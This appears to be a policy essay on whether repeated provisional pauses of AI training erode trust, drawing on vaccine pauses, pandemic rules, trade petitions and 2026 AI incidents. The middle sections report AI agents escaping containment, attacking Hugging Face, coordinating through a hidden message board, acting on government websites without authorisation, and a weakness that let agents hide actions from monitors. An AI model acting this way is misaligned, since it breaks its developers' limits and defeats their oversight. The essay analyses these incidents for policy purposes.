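Pandemic fatigue does seem to exist. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who were more tired of precautions said they followed them less. This could be because people who disliked the rules were more likely both to report fatigue and to break the rules. The researchers therefore also ran an online experiment with 1,584 people, in which they manipulated the loss of motivation that is part of fatigue. Greater fatigue lowered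 people's intention to follow the advice. Intentions are easier to change than behaviour, so the experiment gives little idea of how much fatigue affected what people did.

These studies suggest that compliance with a burdensome order can weaken even when the order is justified. They cannot show how much damage false alarms do, because the virus was a real danger the whole time. Goldstein and colleagues counted strict days the same way whether they came from one long lockdown or several short ones, so their result does not help determine whether renewing one AI pause four times is worse than ordering five separate ones.

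### Confidence after a vaccine pause

In March and April 2021, regulators halted two COVID-19 vaccines on preliminary evidence of danger, investigated, and then mostly allowed their use to resume. These halts are the most similar in form to a provisional AI pause of all the cases here. Many experts warned that stopping a vaccine during a pandemic would damage public confidence.

The first was the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. By 10 March, European authorities had received 30 reports of blood clots among about 5 million people given the vaccine. Several countries stopped using it within days, and most resumed about a week later, after the European Medicines Agency completed its review. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared how vaccination changed in 19 countries that paused and restarted and in 9 that never paused,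 allowing for differences in vaccine supply.

In the countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower than it would have been without the pause, and the share with both doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Use of the AstraZeneca vaccine also hardly changed.

Jain and Lorgelly conclude that regulators should not abandon their usual safety procedures just to protect public confidence. That seems reasonable, but their figures do not rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that the effect on first doses could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about five. People in the nine comparison countries also knew that their neighbours had stopped using the vaccine, so the pause may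 have reduced confidence in both groups.

Trust may also have fallen without lowering vaccination figures, because doses were scarce in early 2021 and a dose that one person refused could go to someone else in the queue. A YouGov poll of about 8,000 people in seven countries, taken between 12 and 18 March, found that more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe. Earlier surveys had found the opposite. The poll cannot separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of the clots, which would have worried people even if no country had stopped using the vaccine.

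US authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021 over a similar clotting problem and allowed it again the same month. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large online surveys of American adults covering the time before, during and after the pause. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant was already rising before the pause, kept rising during it and levelled off afterwards. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

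This evidence is weaker than the European comparison because no group of Americans was unaffected by the pause. The unvaccinated population also became more doubtful as people who wanted a vaccine got one. The surveys are more useful for showing who reacted badly. The effect of the pause depended on how much people already trusted the health authorities, and those it made less willing to get vaccinated became more reluctant about every COVID-19 vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's. Similarly, a pause on one company's model might make people more suspicious of AI in general, or of the regulator if they already distrusted it.

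Many people also missed the explanation. Only 66% of respondents knew about the pause, and of those, 44% named blood clots as the reason without prompting. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) also found gaps in unvaccinated people's understanding of the official message. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to explain a failed test of a half-trained model to the public.

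The vaccine studies are good evidence that a regulator can survive one short pause over a real concern. Neither pause was clearly a false alarm, since the clotting syndrome was rare but serious, and 12 of the 28 European countries later restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine to older people. Nobody in these studies had experienced several pauses in which no problem was found. The studies also measured the public's reactions, not those of the companies whose vaccines were paused.

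### US states that took powers away

Public support for COVID-19 restrictions generally weakened with time but did not collapse, according to research summarised in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*. In a German experiment, the length of a lockdown reduced people's acceptance of it more than its strictness did. Support for social distancing in the United States fell between April and June 2020, then remained stable until November. In Britain, support for the measures weakened over the first year, but on average people still supported all of them.

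Many US state legislatures nevertheless cut the powers used to impose the restrictions. Kaiser Health News found in a September 2021 review that legislators in all 50 states had proposed bills to do this since the pandemic began, and that at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public-health powers. At least 16 states limited health officials' ability to order masks, quarantine or isolation. Idaho let elected county commissioners overrule countywide health orders. Some states also limited how long emergencies could last without renewal by legislators.

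Anger about lockdowns and masks was certainly part of the reason for these laws, but repeated orders alone cannot explain why about half of the states passed them and the rest did not. Governors in all 50 states declared emergencies in 2020, and extensions were common everywhere. Political party is a more obvious difference, since Republican legislators led most of the efforts. Many of them also objected in principle to governors and unelected officials making rules without the legislature.

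Party rivalry is not a complete explanation either. Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a veto by the Republican governor, Mike DeWine, to give itself the power to cancel health orders. The legislators may have been defending their own authority as much as responding to voters. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare states with similar politics but different numbers of orders.

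Public support stayed fairly steady, yet states passed severe new laws, which suggests that a determined minority can matter more than average opinion. An AI regulator would face a greater danger from such a minority, because the few companies that bore the cost of pauses could easily afford to lobby. The state laws also applied to future outbreaks, including those of diseases unrelated to COVID-19. If AI companies won a similar law after several costly pauses, a regulator might have no power to stop the training of a later model, even with strong evidence against it.

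## AI warnings and training pauses from 2019 to 2026

AI companies that wanted a law against repeated pauses would find it easier to get one if legislators believed most AI warnings had been wrong. Some critics already say that AI safety advocates have cried wolf for years. Most of the episodes they cite are warnings rather than pauses, because OpenAI did not pause any training over safety until the summer of 2026.

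### Two early warnings and how critics remember them

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

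Headlines turned OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 into a story about an AI that was too dangerous to release. Critics still cite it as a failed prophecy of disaster, although OpenAI had warned mainly about spam and propaganda. If the warning had been a pause, it would count as unconfirmed, because there was no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months of staged release. That does not prove that releasing everything at once would have been harmless. OpenAI has since reported that propagandists used its later models to write articles and comments, which is roughly the misuse it had feared, but those models were far better than GPT-2.

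The second episode is the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that the laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. The laboratories carried on, and the following months were uneventful. Critics later treated the letter as if it had predicted a catastrophe in those months, though it gave no date for one.

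The letter was neither a correct warning nor a false alarm, because it named no particular training run that investigators could have examined and cleared. This also makes the letter hard to refute, so critics have some reason to be annoyed.

### The restriction of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. These organisations used it to secure their own software. No training stopped. Few people could try the model, so the public had to take much of the warning on trust.

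The public evidence supported part of the warning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed it in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The review found that Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. As with GPT-2, a company had withheld a model as dangerous and soon afterwards released something similar. The evidence behind the two warnings differed, which a person who judged them by that pattern alone would miss.

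Also in June, Anthropic published a report on a slowdown that outsiders could verify, and critics called it marketing. Their suspicion is reasonable, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. But a company with a commercial motive can still describe a risk correctly. Epoch's approach of comparing the claim with the evidence is more useful to a regulator than arguing about Anthropic's sincerity.

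### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had left the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and that hundreds joined the attack. The agents also hacked four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been working together for months, leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

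The resulting pause included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.) Most headlines gave two weeks as the length of the whole pause. Two OpenAI statements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, show that other work stopped for longer.

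| Work that stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Gradually, after a review of each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August, about a month after the pause began |
| Work on the unreleased model Astra that fell short of new security rules | In stages, with a significant number of workloads still stopped on 18 August |
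| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI moved safety research into the new, more secure environments first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI continued to work on products for customers throughout.

The company said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This excludes the cost of the delay, which may have been much larger. The new monitoring also permanently adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. On $100 million of such computing, that would be $20 million, more than the highest estimate for the investigation.

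In return, OpenAI got stronger isolation for code written by its models, tighter limits on internet access and continuous testing of its defences. It had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tool use by models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model.

The new monitoring comes with a rule that works like a small provisional pause. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule applies no matter how many alerts came before.

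This could produce many false alarms, and the teams might tire of them as nurses tire of alarms from bedside monitors. Requiring proof that an alert is false should help, because a tired employee cannot simply assume that it is. But somebody who has seen 50 false alerts may accept weaker proof for the next one. Outsiders would need to know how many alerts prove false to judge how serious this problem is.

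### The alarm over Astra

A separate alarm began on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded after a few days of tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. Under the company's safety policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above "High", the next level down.

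OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued its tests. This is the closest that any episode in AI's history has come to a provisional pause, because OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence about one model and checked that evidence while part of the work was paused.

On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed the finding. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, and a score inflated by memorised answers would have made the alarm false, so the testers built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them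 into working attacks.

Some press coverage described the risk as established before this confirmation. Forlini wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but in its statement that day OpenAI called the evidence preliminary and said only that the model "may" meet the threshold. If the later tests had cleared Astra, readers could have concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn a finding, when it had only reported a suspicion.

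OpenAI also said on 1 September that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a release. The safeguards restrict what Astra will do for its users, but testers with special access can still check the original danger by measuring what it is able to do. In this respect, the reason for a pause is easier to confirm when it is a dangerous ability than when it is bad behaviour, which developers may train away before anyone has finished studying it.

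OpenAI was judging its own model, although it had promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on the tests. It also confirmed only that the model could do harm, not that it was inclined to. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The Astra pause could therefore seem unnecessary to someone who thinks a pause is justified only if the model itself is likely to misbehave, but not to someone who worries about criminals using or stealing the model.

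The Critical label may have been easy to believe because OpenAI had never used it before. OpenAI published the policy in December 2023 and had given other warnings since then, such as in June 2025, when its models approached the High level in biology. Like the hospital alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, the Critical label stood out from routine warnings. If OpenAI labels every new model Critical from now on, the label will no longer help people distinguish between models.

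Astra's users will see more false alarms than any regulator will. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. People who approve 20 harmless actions in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. OpenAI plans to adjust the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

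### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access from a closed environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. On 25 September, the company announced that it had again stopped training its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the stop also covered evaluations and any use of those models with tools. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running.

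The monitoring set up after the first pause worked, but stopping the run took too long. An alert appeared within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run lasted about two hours too long. TechSpot attributes the delay to the failed shutdown, so there is no reason to think that staff had alarm fatigue. A regulator that measured only how quickly staff acknowledged alarms would have missed this failure at OpenAI.

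OpenAI said it would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own defences again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also barred internet access, and training resumed on 1 October. During the exercise, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and reported it to the tool's maintainers, which helped many organisations uninvolved in the pause.

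OpenAI did not resume the run in which the model had escaped. It planned a new run with more training against such behaviour, although 北京商报 reports that the old run had already penalised it. Discarding a run can cost much more than pausing it for a week, and a regulator that counted only days of delay would miss this cost.

The second pause lasted between 6 and 11 days, depending on whether it is counted from the incident or the announcement. Together, the two pauses stopped training of the latest models for about 20 to 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. In Gan's model, that would give a rival only a small part of the time it needed to catch up. But if OpenAI paused for that long every ten weeks, it would lose about a third of the year's training time for its latest models.

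Many readers probably misunderstood why the second pause happened. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked it to incidents that summer, when OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. No private information seems to have leaked in those incidents. OpenAI's incident report, however, linked the pause to the escape on 20 September. Anyone who judged the pause by the summer incidents alone might think it an overreaction.

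Kahn concludes from the second escape that the improvements made after the first pause were insufficient. TechSpot describes the escaped model only as an internal research model, so it may have been unrelated to the large run that restarted in August. Either way, OpenAI had judged its defences good enough to resume, and within weeks it found that they were not. Clearing a dangerous run after an investigation is as serious a mistake as missing the danger in a test, and a regulator afraid of a reputation for false alarms would be more likely to clear one.

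On 17 September, three days before the escape, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). When it announced the second pause, it said that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed and other problems emerged. A Bayesian listener hearing this would be less surprised by a third pause. However, OpenAI did not estimate how often it would pause or how many pauses would be needed, so nobody can check its forecast against the record.

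### Anthropic's partial pauses

Anthropic paused less of its work. In July and August 2026 it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had left the test environment and reached real systems. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. According to 北京商报, Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training.

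It is unclear how much this slowed Anthropic, because the company itself decided which training was essential. A regulator would have to define "essential", and developers would have good reason to argue that their most important run qualified.

The review is more useful as evidence about base rates. Three escapes in 141,000 test runs is about one in 47,000. A monitor that caught all three but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 safe test runs would produce about 141 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alerts would be right. A company could tolerate this if each alert took a few minutes to check, but not if each one stopped a training run for a month, because the pauses would add up to about 12 years.

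### How the alarms turned out

The outcomes that apply to pauses (confirmed, false, unconfirmed or dishonest) also fit most of these warnings.

| Alarm | What the developers held back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The full model | Unconfirmed |
| Open letter (2023) | Nothing | No specific suspicion to check |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | General release | Partly confirmed |
| Hugging Face attack (July 2026) | Training and other research | Confirmed before the pause |
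| Astra (August 2026) | Work below the new security standard | Confirmed during the pause, then reduced by safeguards |
| Escapes from Anthropic's tests (disclosed in 2026) | Non-essential training | Escapes confirmed, but no finding about the paused training |
| Internet access (September 2026) | Training, evaluations and tool use | Confirmed before the pause |

None of these was strictly a false alarm. None was a harassing request either, because each company restricted only its own work. If only 27% of alarms were right, as in the 100-run example, there would be about a 2% chance that all three of OpenAI's 2026 alarms were right.

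But that calculation makes the record look better than it is. In July and September, OpenAI stopped work after the agents had already escaped, so it knew its containment had failed. A pause after an accident is almost certain to count as confirmed. A regulator that acted earlier, on a worrying test result, would be wrong much more often but might also prevent more harm. Astra is the only case of this kind, and one correct alarm would be unsurprising even if most such alarms were false.

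The result also depends on how one describes the danger. The September incident confirmed that a model could reach the internet without permission, but not that it would have done serious damage. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. A critic could accept every fact about the pause and still think OpenAI had stopped its research over a few questions to a chatbot. To avoid this argument, whoever orders a pause should write down at the start exactly what danger they suspect.

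Misses are much easier to find than false alarms in the 2026 record. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions online. TechSpot reports that one agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Reuters reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

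This comparison is partly unfair because companies have to tell the victims about an escape but don't have to report an alert that came to nothing. There may be hundreds of false alarms that nobody outside the companies knows about. Still, the public record gives a regulator more reason to worry about alarms that came too late than about false ones.

### How ordered pauses could differ

OpenAI chose what to stop, when to stop it and when to start again, so it could keep its products running and pause only the work that worried it. A regulator would know less about the company's systems and might have to stop more work to be sure of stopping the dangerous part. An ordered pause could therefore easily cost more than a voluntary one of the same length.

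A company has no reason to evade its own pause, so OpenAI's record could not have revealed evasion like that of the landowners who felled their trees early. The two pauses are also weak evidence of whether a company would obey an order it thought mistaken, because OpenAI agreed with the reasons for stopping. Developers that saw no danger would probably resist most, and they would rarely appear in a record of voluntary pauses.

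OpenAI also chose when to disclose this information. It announced the two-week halt on 18 August, after the halt had ended, and said on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October. Rivals therefore had little chance to plan around the first halt. A government that had to publish its orders and defend them in court would find it harder to keep a halt secret.

Two pauses in three months are also too few to show alarm fatigue. The second may have been shorter because OpenAI was losing patience, because the problem was smaller, or because the staff had learned to do the work faster. Distinguishing these explanations would require a longer series of pauses, ideally including some that proved unnecessary. A pause at a company that was losing customers to a rival would also help, since neither of OpenAI's pauses seems to have interrupted its sales.

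They do show that a leading developer can stop its most important training and restart it within weeks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such slowdowns between laboratories and between countries. OpenAI's experience deciding which workloads could safely restart might help a regulator write narrower orders.

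### Reactions in politics and business

In the week of the second pause, President Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown, but the reason he gave was rivalry with China: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Nothing in these remarks suggests that earlier false alarms had made him less receptive to warnings. A better record of warnings would probably not persuade someone who thinks that the people giving them want America to lose.

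Congress was more receptive. Lawmakers pressed AI companies to slow down, the Senate opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and some of the concern led to legislation such as the AI Kill Switch Act. Senator Bernie Sanders had already called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building AI data centres, to give democracy "a chance to catch up". He wanted a general halt, and his call, like the 2023 letter, did not depend on evidence about any particular model.

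The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, which made some people more suspicious. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed a slowdown proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and TechSpot reports that this has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so critics could see its warnings as advertising to investors.

That suspicion fits some warnings better than others. By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic signalled to investors that it had something rare and powerful. OpenAI's pauses made public that the company had lost control of its agents, failed to notice for months and then lost control of another one after promising to do better. A company seems unlikely to invent that story to sell shares, though it might still present an unavoidable pause as a sign of responsibility. Forlini notes that OpenAI described its two-week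 pause as "pacing model development", which echoed a public letter in which safety experts had asked for coordinated pacing.

Opinion polls give no sign that Americans stopped worrying about AI after the early warnings. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 52% in summer 2023 and 50% in June 2025. In April 2023, just after the open letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it.

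Concern barely moved in the two years after the letter, which might suggest that the letter did not damage the credibility of AI warnings. But Pew's question also covers worries about jobs, privacy and much else, so someone could lose all faith in predictions of catastrophe and still give the same answer. The polls also predate OpenAI's pauses, so they cannot show how the public reacted to those pauses.

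### Whether AI safety advocates cried wolf

Critics say that advocates called GPT-2 too dangerous, then demanded a halt after GPT-4, and that nothing terrible followed either time. They conclude that people should discount the next warning from the same source. A Bayesian would agree, but would first have to determine what the source had predicted.

Several of the warnings counted as failures were not failed predictions, since neither the GPT-2 announcement nor the 2023 letter predicted a disaster by a particular date. Critics also tend to treat companies, campaigners and academics as one source, although these groups often disagree. Judging their warnings fairly would require a separate record for each group.

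In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander criticizes the argument that fears about AI can be dismissed because earlier generations worried needlessly about coffee. One failed prediction shows that such predictions can fail, which nobody doubted. Showing that they usually fail would require a fair sample of past warnings, including those that came true.

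Someone who dismisses every alarm may have an excellent record only because danger is rare. Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) illustrates this with a security guard who blames every noise on the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because he would also dismiss the sound of a burglar. Similarly, a critic who called every run in the 100-run example safe would be right 98% of the time but would miss both dangerous runs.

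Some critics treat every unfulfilled warning as false. The best-known reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, is the parable about the boy who cried "5% chance of wolf". As the earlier arithmetic showed, this reply can also protect an alarmist from criticism for years.

These replies weaken the charge, but they may not help a regulator much, because a source can lose credibility for a prediction it never made. Legislators are more likely to remember a headline about GPT-2 than OpenAI's careful wording, and residents of tornado counties formed their opinions of warnings without knowing the official figures.

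In 2026, AI agents at two companies repeatedly left their test environments and acted against their developers' wishes, which strengthened the warning that they might do so. These events are also some evidence for fears of much worse outcomes, because many of the feared scenarios involve losing control of a model, but they are weak evidence for the most extreme claims. On the day OpenAI announced its second pause, for example, Bill Gates said that misuse of AI tools could cause a disaster on the scale of a billion deaths. An agent sending questions to a chatbot is little evidence for or against that claim.

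Exaggeration could also damage the credibility that accurate warnings have earned. In September a claim spread online that AI had secretly planted self-copying instructions across the internet. 北京商报 traces it to an interview in which Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, passed on an unnamed laboratory head's opinion about what the escaped agents might have done. OpenAI has not confirmed the claim. It published research on self-copying instructions that month, but it had produced them in simulations and saw no effect outside those simulations. If the rumour proves false, critics may count it as another failed AI warning, like the one about GPT-2, even though OpenAI never made the claim.

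## How rivals use safety and trade procedures to delay each other

None of the AI pauses of 2026 began with a competitor's request, so they cannot show whether rivals would abuse a system of ordered pauses. Manufacturers and drug companies have used similar systems for decades. Manufacturers can ask a government agency to examine a competitor's imports, and drug companies can ask one to examine a cheaper version of their own medicine. The competitor often loses business while officials consider the request.

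### Why a failed request can still pay

A provisional pause stops a run before investigators have established the facts. If they clear the model after 30 days, the finding may repair the developer's reputation but can't restore the lost time, so a rival that wanted only to cause a delay will have succeeded.

Suppose that a harassing pause request costs *K* to prepare and has a chance *q* of leading to a pause. The pause lasts *T* days, each worth *g* to the rival. There is also a chance *r* that the regulator judges the request abusive and imposes a fine of *F*. On average, the request is profitable if

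*qTg* > *K* + *rF*

The danger of the model matters to this rival only through *q*, because better evidence makes a pause more likely.

For example, suppose each day of delay is worth $500,000 to a rival, and a request costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of causing a 30-day pause. With no penalty, the rival makes an average profit of $1 million per request, even though nine in ten fail. Ten requests would make an average profit of $10 million, with a 65% chance of at least one pause. If the regulator recognised only 5% of such requests as abusive, it would have to fine the rival more than $20 million for each one it recognised to make them unprofitable. If it recognised 20%, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough.

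A rival's later requests for a pause may take less work than its first, because it can reuse its arguments. They also take up investigators' time, which could make every pause longer. But a regulator who notices the pattern will be harder to persuade. How much the rival gains from each day of delay also depends on the rules. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a rival with a similar model would have to stop its own run too, so it would gain much less than if the regulator stopped only the accused developer.

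### Import investigations that work like duties

A foreign company is dumping if it sells goods abroad for less than it charges at home, or for less than they cost to make. US manufacturers can petition for extra duties on dumped imports. In *Measuring Industry-Specific Protection*, Staiger and Wolak (1994) measured how imports changed at each stage of the investigations that followed such petitions between 1980 and 1985.

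Petitioners passed the early stages easily. The International Trade Commission had 45 days to make a preliminary decision on whether the imports had harmed a US industry, so it relied heavily on what the petitioner told it. It decided in the petitioner's favour for 86% of products. The Commerce Department then made a preliminary finding on dumping, which went against the importers 93% of the time. From that point, importers had to post a deposit or bond for duties they might never owe. Only 35% of the products that passed the first stage ended up with duties. Another 21% received a negative finding, and petitioners withdrew their complaints for 42%, usually after reaching a price agreement with the foreign companies.

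Imports rose slightly after an antidumping petition, probably because buyers were stocking up. After the preliminary dumping finding, they fell by about $25 million a year (in 1972 dollars), almost exactly as much as under actual duties. Importers cut back because the government could apply any eventual duties to goods that had arrived since the preliminary finding. Over a year-long investigation, a petitioner could expect about half the relief that duties imposed on the day it filed would have provided. An AI developer that expected a pause might similarly delay an expensive training run before anyone had ordered one.

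Staiger and Wolak also looked for "process filers", companies that petition for the sake of the investigation and don't expect to win. They estimated that about 3.5% of industries behaved like this, or roughly ten of the 338 in their data. The steel industry was the most likely process filer. When process filers petitioned, imports fell immediately. Petitions from other industries were five and a half times as likely to end in duties as petitions from the ten most likely process filers.

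Nobody can observe a company's reasons for filing, so this estimate depends on a model. The model treats an industry as a process filer if it files more petitions when it has more spare capacity, on the theory that companies with idle factories most want to avoid a price war. Michael Katz, an economist whose comments appear with the paper, asked why a case that nobody expects to succeed would change anyone's behaviour. The paper's explanation is that price cuts during an investigation make a finding of harm more likely, so foreign companies keep their prices up until it ends.

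Filing could easily cost $500,000 or more, which helps explain why most industries did not file for a year's relief. But Staiger and Wolak quote a trade lawyer's 1992 view that $400,000 was money well spent for a struggling steel mill, even without a final ruling. Over the whole period, investigations reduced total US imports by only 0.26%, compared with 4.37% for duties and for agreements to stop dumping. Harassment was therefore a small part of the law's effect on trade, concentrated in a few industries with a lot to gain. An AI pause regime would cover only a few companies, and nearly all of them could afford the filing cost many times over.

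In November 2001, trade ministers meeting in Doha adopted a rule against repeated petitions as part of a World Trade Organization (WTO) decision on implementation. If someone files a new petition within 365 days of a negative finding on the same product from the same country, officials must examine it "with special care". They may not open another investigation unless this examination indicates that circumstances have changed.

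This is a cooling-off period with an exception for new facts, and it is much weaker than the fixed waiting times in the WTO's rules on safeguards, another kind of import restriction. A petitioner can avoid it by naming a slightly different product or another exporting country. The 365 days also don't start if the petitioner withdraws its petition before a negative finding, as petitioners did for 42% of the products that passed the first stage in the 1980s. A pause regime that copied the rule exactly would protect a developer after a false alarm but not after an unconfirmed pause, which also ends without a negative finding.

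### Petitions against cheaper medicines

Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refrain from an action. Members of the public use these petitions to raise safety concerns. The seller of a brand-name drug can also use one to argue that the FDA should not approve a competitor's generic version until the competitor has done more tests.

The FDA rejects most petitions of this kind. Carrier and Minniti found in *Citizen Petitions* (2016) that it denied 92% of those aimed at pending generics between 2011 and 2015. The agency's own figures show a lower denial rate. Of 124 petitions resolved between fiscal years 2008 and 2013, the FDA denied 83 (67%), granted 8 and partly granted 31, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Excluding the partly granted and withdrawn petitions raises the denial rate to 91%, so much of the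 gap could come from how each count treats mixed decisions.

A high denial rate does not prove bad faith. A petition with an 8% chance of preventing a disaster 100 times as harmful as the delay would be worth filing. Showing that a company wanted only the delay requires evidence of what the company believed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, claimed to have found such evidence in the case of Vancocin.

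Vancocin capsules are an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection. ViroPharma, a small company that Shire later bought, acquired them in 2004 and earned all its revenue from them until 2009. No patent protected the capsules, and the main barrier to competitors was the FDA's recommendation that they test generic versions on patients. In February 2006, the FDA told one competitor that a cheaper laboratory test of how the capsules dissolve would be enough. ViroPharma petitioned against this the next month.

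The FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017) counts 43 submissions by ViroPharma to the FDA by April 2012, as well as three lawsuits. Before the first petition, a consultant warned ViroPharma that it could not persuade the FDA without clinical data, and according to the FTC the company never supplied any. Another consultant listed petitions and lawsuits among the "tactics" that could slow down generic approvals. In 2008 a consulting firm told ViroPharma that its petition was the only thing holding up a generic. The company kept filing even after a panel of 16 independent experts voted unanimously for the laboratory test in August 2009.

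ViroPharma also raised some arguments late. In March 2009 it told the FDA for the first time that the capsules contained a secret inactive ingredient that might affect how they dissolved. The FTC says the company had known about the ingredient since 2004. A petitioner that holds arguments back can reopen a discussion each time it is about to end.

On 9 April 2012 the FDA rejected the petition and approved three generics, five years after the first competitor had applied. Tyler (2020) reports in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* that the company lost 70% of its Vancocin sales within a few months. Since sales were almost $300 million in 2011, each month of delay by that point protected about $17 million of revenue, far more than any plausible filing cost.

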